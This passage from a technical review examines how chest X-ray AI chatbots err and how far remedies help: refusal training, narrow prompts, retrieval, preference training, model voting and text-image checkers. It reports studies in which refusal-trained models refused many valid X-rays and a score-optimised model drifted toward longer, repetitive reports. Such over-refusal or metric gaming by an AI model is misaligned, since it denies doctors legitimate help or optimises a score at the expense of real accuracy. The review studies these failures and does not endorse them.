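The method worked least well when the wrong image was of the same kind as the right one, and chest X-rays were among the subjects with the most remaining errors. If a hospital sent 1,000 requests and 10 had another patient's X-ray attached, then at the rates in the table the untrained model would answer about 4 of those 10 and refuse 26 of the 990 good requests. The trained model would answer only 2 of the 10 but refuse 147 good requests, so many that few doctors would keep using it.

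Refusal rates also varied by chance between runs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of valid images across its four runs, and InternVL3-8B refused 44.3% in one run. Developers can adjust the refusal rate after training. In one run, this adjustment cut refusals of valid images from 29.2% to 10.0%, and the model then answered 10.3% of the questions about blank or wrong images.

Ordinary fine-tuning made the problem worse. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions paired with the right image raised the share of blank and wrong images it treated as valid from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding questions that the right image could not answer, with refusals as the correct response, still left this share at 77.3%, so the training data had to include blank and wrong images.

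NVIDIA included a small set of refusal examples in the training data for NV-Reason-CXR-3B. According to *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, the set covers everyday photographs, other medical scans such as CT and ultrasound, and off-topic questions. The developers say it reduces answers to accidental inputs but is not meant to be complete. Their list does not include blank images or another patient's chest X-ray. In the TIDE experiments, a model trained to decline only images of a different kind still answered 67.8% of questions about blank images and 47.8% of questions about wrong images of the same kind, so NVIDIA's examples may not help much with either.

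### Narrower questions and marked regions

Wang and Li recommend yes-or-no questions as the most cost-effective first safeguard. In their tests, the five chatbots' error rates were 18 to 75 percentage points lower, and 55 points lower on average, for a question about one finding than for an open description. Much of that gap could arise because an open description can be wrong about any of 12 findings, so a doctor who asked about all 12 separately might get just as many wrong answers.

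Narrow questions can also leave disease unreported, because a doctor who asks only about fluid may not hear about a pneumothorax. A fixed list of questions that includes the urgent findings would avoid this, but it would not help with a model such as LLaVA-NeXT, which answered yes to nearly everything.

Sharma and colleagues tried guiding models to particular parts of the X-ray. They took paths that radiologists had traced with a cursor while thinking aloud and added them to the prompt as text, without changing the image or retraining the model. They also used random points for comparison. They tested three types of path on 300 X-rays, half of them normal. The table shows the results for narrow paths, which covered the smallest part of the chest.

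| Result without a hint | Change with a hint | Qwen3-VL-8B: random points | Qwen3-VL-8B: narrow path | MedGemma 1.5: random points | MedGemma 1.5: narrow path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal, nothing correct found | Recovered | 12% | 70% | 41% | 76% |
| Normal, disease invented | Now called normal | 21% | 83% | 14% | 93% |
| Abnormal, something correct found | Correct findings per X-ray | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
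| Abnormal, something correct found | Invented findings per X-ray | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| Normal, called normal | Invented findings per X-ray | +0.8 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.5 |

The hints helped most where the models had failed completely. On abnormal X-rays that MedGemma had already read partly correctly, the hints added more invented findings than correct ones. The results were better on normal X-rays. MedGemma read 78 of the 150 correctly without hints, and would read at least about 106 correctly with the narrow path, even if every newly invented finding were on a different X-ray.

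It isn't clear why the narrow paths worked best. They stay near the center of the chest, while the line of a pneumothorax is at the edge of the lung. The radiologists who searched narrowly also agreed with the original reports less often (68.3%) than those who searched broadly (78.2%). Random points recovered 41% of MedGemma's complete misses, so part of the benefit may come from a second, more structured request. The method would save little work if a radiologist had to read each X-ray first to supply the path.

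### Adding reports from similar X-rays

In retrieval, software searches a collection for X-rays that resemble the new one and adds their reports to the request sent to the chatbot. A hospital can do this with its own reports and without retraining the model.

Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, measured the effect on 100 examinations from MIMIC-CXR. They gave LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose model, the reports from the three most similar examinations in a pool of 400. In a third version of the test, they gave it reports chosen to describe different diseases.

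| Reports supplied | F1 for findings | Texts with an unsupported finding | Texts with an unsupported finding that was in the supplied reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 32% | 0% |
| Three most similar | 0.402 | 80% | 76% |
| Mismatched | 0.043 | 98% | 98% |

Retrieving similar reports doubled the F1 score, but three-quarters of the texts then included a finding from another patient's report that the patient's own report did not support. Coincidence explains part of this, but only 18% of the texts written without retrieval shared an unsupported finding with the same similar reports.

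When given similar reports from other patients, the model often copied whole phrases from them. 95% of its texts contained a run of eight words that was in those reports but not in the patient's own. The copied details included another patient's catheter and a missing breast. A doctor might take such specific details as a sign that the model had examined the image closely.

Patients with normal X-rays face a particular risk, because the software retrieved at least one abnormal report in 24 of the 28 normal cases. It matched images mainly by anatomy and the way they were taken. A stricter similarity requirement would not have solved this, because 84% of texts contained a copied false finding for the closest matches, compared with 80% for the most distant.

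Keeping only reports that shared enough findings with the new X-ray removed 61% of the unsupported material without losing useful findings. But the researchers chose those reports using the correct labels, which a hospital would not have. The pool of reports was also small and the model was not specialized, so a larger system might do better.

Another option is to retrieve less text. *AR-RRG* (2026) notes that a complete report usually covers several parts of the chest, most of which may be irrelevant to the new patient. It describes an earlier system that reduced invented findings and false comparisons with earlier scans by retrieving only key phrases.

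### Training on preferred answers

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. The most common method, direct preference optimization, minimizes this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(*p*(better) / *p₀*(better)) − log(*p*(worse) / *p₀*(worse))])

Here *p* is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and *p₀* is the probability it assigned before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed setting. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. Unlike ordinary training, which only rewards good text, this method also penalizes bad text.

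Preference training depends on how developers choose the better answer, and a score that is good for ranking reports can still be a poor target for training. Because radiologists' time is expensive, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CheXalign*, had the model CheXagent write four reports for each X-ray and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With pairs chosen by GREEN, the reports at first became much longer and more repetitive. When the researchers selected their training settings with a version of GREEN that penalizes length, the average report grew only from 56 words to 69, and the GREEN score still rose by 31%. Choosing pairs with BERTScore, which isn't specific to medicine, improved the detection of labeled findings more, raising the average label score from 47.9 to 53.7, compared with 51.4 when GREEN chose the pairs.

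Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CheXPO*, applied preference training to explanations. When their model answered a question correctly but with low confidence, they changed the side, disease or severity in a copy of the explanation and used that copy as the worse answer. Training on these pairs, together with examples the model had got wrong, raised performance by a relative 8.9%. This approach directly penalizes a false reason attached to a right answer, which a reward based only on labels cannot do. But GPT-4o wrote the explanations treated as correct, using radiologists' reports, so the training could still reward a reason that no radiologist gave. Liang and colleagues also warn that careless preference training can make a model favor common findings even more, and they selected difficult cases to counter this.

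Preference training can also teach a model to leave out real findings, because radiologists don't write down everything they see. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists reviewed X-rays from CheXpert. The original reports did not mention 14 of the 32 enlarged hearts that at least one of the two considered present, or 16 of the 142 pleural effusions. If training treats these unmentioned findings as absent, it penalizes the model for correctly reporting them.

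Their method treats an unmentioned finding as unknown. A language model edits each answer into two versions, one with the finding and one without it. The training loss then combines three averages:

loss = α × *A* − α × *B* + *C*

*A* is the penalty for preferring the version without the finding, averaged over X-rays whose reports mention it. *C* is the penalty for preferring the version with the finding, averaged over all X-rays. Some of those patients have the finding, so *C* wrongly penalizes the model for them. Subtracting α × *B* corrects this, where *B* is the same penalty as *C* but averaged over X-rays known to show the finding, and α is the estimated share of all patients who have it.

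In a controlled test, the researchers deleted up to 30% of the true mentions from the training data. The corrected method kept its sensitivity at about 0.76, while ordinary preference training missed more cases as the deletions increased. On real reports, the corrected method raised sensitivity, but some models gave more false alarms. It found no more of the unreported enlarged hearts than ordinary preference training did. The correction assumes that radiologists omit findings at random, but the unreported enlarged hearts differed systematically from the reported ones. Overestimating α makes the model report disease too readily.

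### Voting among several models

Models make different mistakes, so a hospital could run several and keep only the findings that enough of them report. For example, if six models read an X-ray that shows a pleural effusion and a small pneumothorax but a normal heart, the hospital would keep the pneumothorax only if enough of the six reported it.

| Finding | Present? | Models that report it | One vote needed | Two votes needed | Three votes needed |
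|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | Yes | 5 | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Pneumothorax | Yes | 1 | Reported | Lost | Lost |
| Enlarged heart | No | 2 | Invented | Invented | Removed |

Requiring three votes removes the invented heart problem but also the pneumothorax, which is the most urgent finding. No threshold gets all three right.

Voting strengthens whatever most models already do. In HalluCXR, the models missed 71.2% of pneumothoraces. If six models each had an independent 28.8% chance of detecting one, at least three would report it only 23% of the time, less often than a single model would. For a finding that each model detects 75% of the time, requiring at least three votes raises the detection rate to 96%.

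Wang and Li found this trade-off when they combined their six models.

| Rule for reporting a finding | Fabrication rate | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model reports it | 32.9% | 12.4% |
| At least two | 14.9% | 30.0% |
| At least three | 5.4% | 53.0% |
| At least four | 0.8% | 72.7% |
| Votes weighted by each model's record on that finding | 5.0% | 51.9% |

The paper's headline result, an 84.8% drop in fabrication, comes from comparing the last row with the first. The first row counts a finding if any of the six models mentions it, so it includes every finding that any of them fabricated. A hospital that switched from one model to the weighted vote would probably see a smaller drop. The weighted vote also missed about half of the real findings.

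Wang and Li suggest voting as a filter before a person reviews the X-ray. Minority votes are worth keeping for that purpose. A radiologist who saw that one model in six had reported a pneumothorax would know where to look, although keeping such votes would also bring back some false alarms. Voting combines only lists of findings, so someone still has to choose or write an explanation for the result.

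### Checking the text against the image

A separate program can check the chatbot's answer for errors. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) describes one called RAD-LINTER. An image classifier first gives the X-ray a score between 0 and 1 for each of nine findings. A small language model then compares these scores with the report. If the score for fluid is high but the report does not clearly say that fluid is present, the program flags the report. It also flags any finding that the report describes as present but that has a low score.

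Cheng and colleagues designed the test so that the program had to use both the report and the scores. They took two reports, one that described a finding as present and one that didn't, and paired each once with a high score for that finding and once with a low score. This gave two consistent pairs and two inconsistent ones. A program that used only the report, or only the scores, would get half of them right.

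RAD-LINTER judged 98.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program that searched for keywords and negations. It got all four pairs right in 94.4% of the groups, compared with 56.5% for the keyword program. The keyword program did worse mainly because it had more trouble with uncertain phrases such as "possible effusion". The two programs were about equally good at noticing when a report left out or denied a finding with a high score.

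These figures do not show that RAD-LINTER would catch 98.5% of a chatbot's errors. Radiologists wrote the reports, the scores came from other patients' X-rays, and a flag counted as correct whenever the report disagreed with the score, even if the score was wrong. None of the main test's cases concerned pneumothorax. If the classifier and the chatbot both miss the faint line of a pneumothorax, the program will not flag the error. It also cannot use a single score for fluid to detect that a report puts the fluid on the wrong side. Cheng and colleagues say a clinician must review each flag, and they propose testing the program next on X-rays paired with their own reports.

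RAD-LINTER does not check why a chatbot reported a finding either. If a chatbot correctly reported a pneumothorax because it had detected a chest drain, the finding would pass, provided the classifier also gave pneumothorax a high score.

### Who can catch the remaining errors

Even combined, these remedies don't remove every error, so a chatbot's safety depends on who reads its text and what that person can check.

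| Use | What the reader has | Who can catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report | The original image, the history and earlier X-rays | The radiologist who signs the report |
| Teaching | An X-ray whose diagnosis doctors have already confirmed | A teacher, or a student with the confirmed answer |
| Advice to a patient | Often only a photograph and the chatbot's text | Usually nobody, before the patient acts on it |

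Drafting reports is the use best protected against AI errors. In the 12-hospital study, the AI drafts missed some urgent pneumothoraces, but a radiologist read every image before the report went out. This protection weakens if radiologists stop checking, which is most tempting when the draft describes a normal chest.

In teaching, a chatbot's mistake does not directly harm a patient, and a teacher can use it as an exercise by asking students to find the false statement. A student who practices alone has less protection, because they can use the confirmed diagnosis to check the chatbot's answer but not its reasoning. For example, they could pick up NV-Reason-CXR-3B's mistake of treating a chest drain as evidence of a pneumothorax.

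Patients have the least protection from a chatbot's errors. Refusal training might stop the chatbot from interpreting a blank image, but the other remedies leave errors that someone with medical training would have to notice. A chatbot could still help patients by explaining the words in a radiologist's report, because their doctor can correct a misunderstanding. It is much riskier for patients to decide whether to go to hospital based only on the chatbot's reading of an X-ray.

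Microsoft states that LLaVA-Med is unsuitable for any clinical setting, and Lee and colleagues rule out clinical use of CXR-LLaVA without extensive validation. TIDE's developers also warn against using a model trained with their method as a standalone clinical decision system. These warnings don't prevent clinical use, since anyone can download LLaVA-Med and ask it about a real patient.

Regulators generally decide whether a product is a medical device by its intended purpose. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises doctors from medical device regulation, but not software that analyzes medical images. Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for diagnosis is in class IIa or higher, which requires an assessment by an independent body. South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety published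 guidelines in January 2025 for approving medical devices that use generative AI. A company that sells software to draft chest X-ray reports therefore needs to show regulators evidence for that use. A general chatbot offered for everyday questions may fall outside these rules, even when a patient uploads an X-ray to it.
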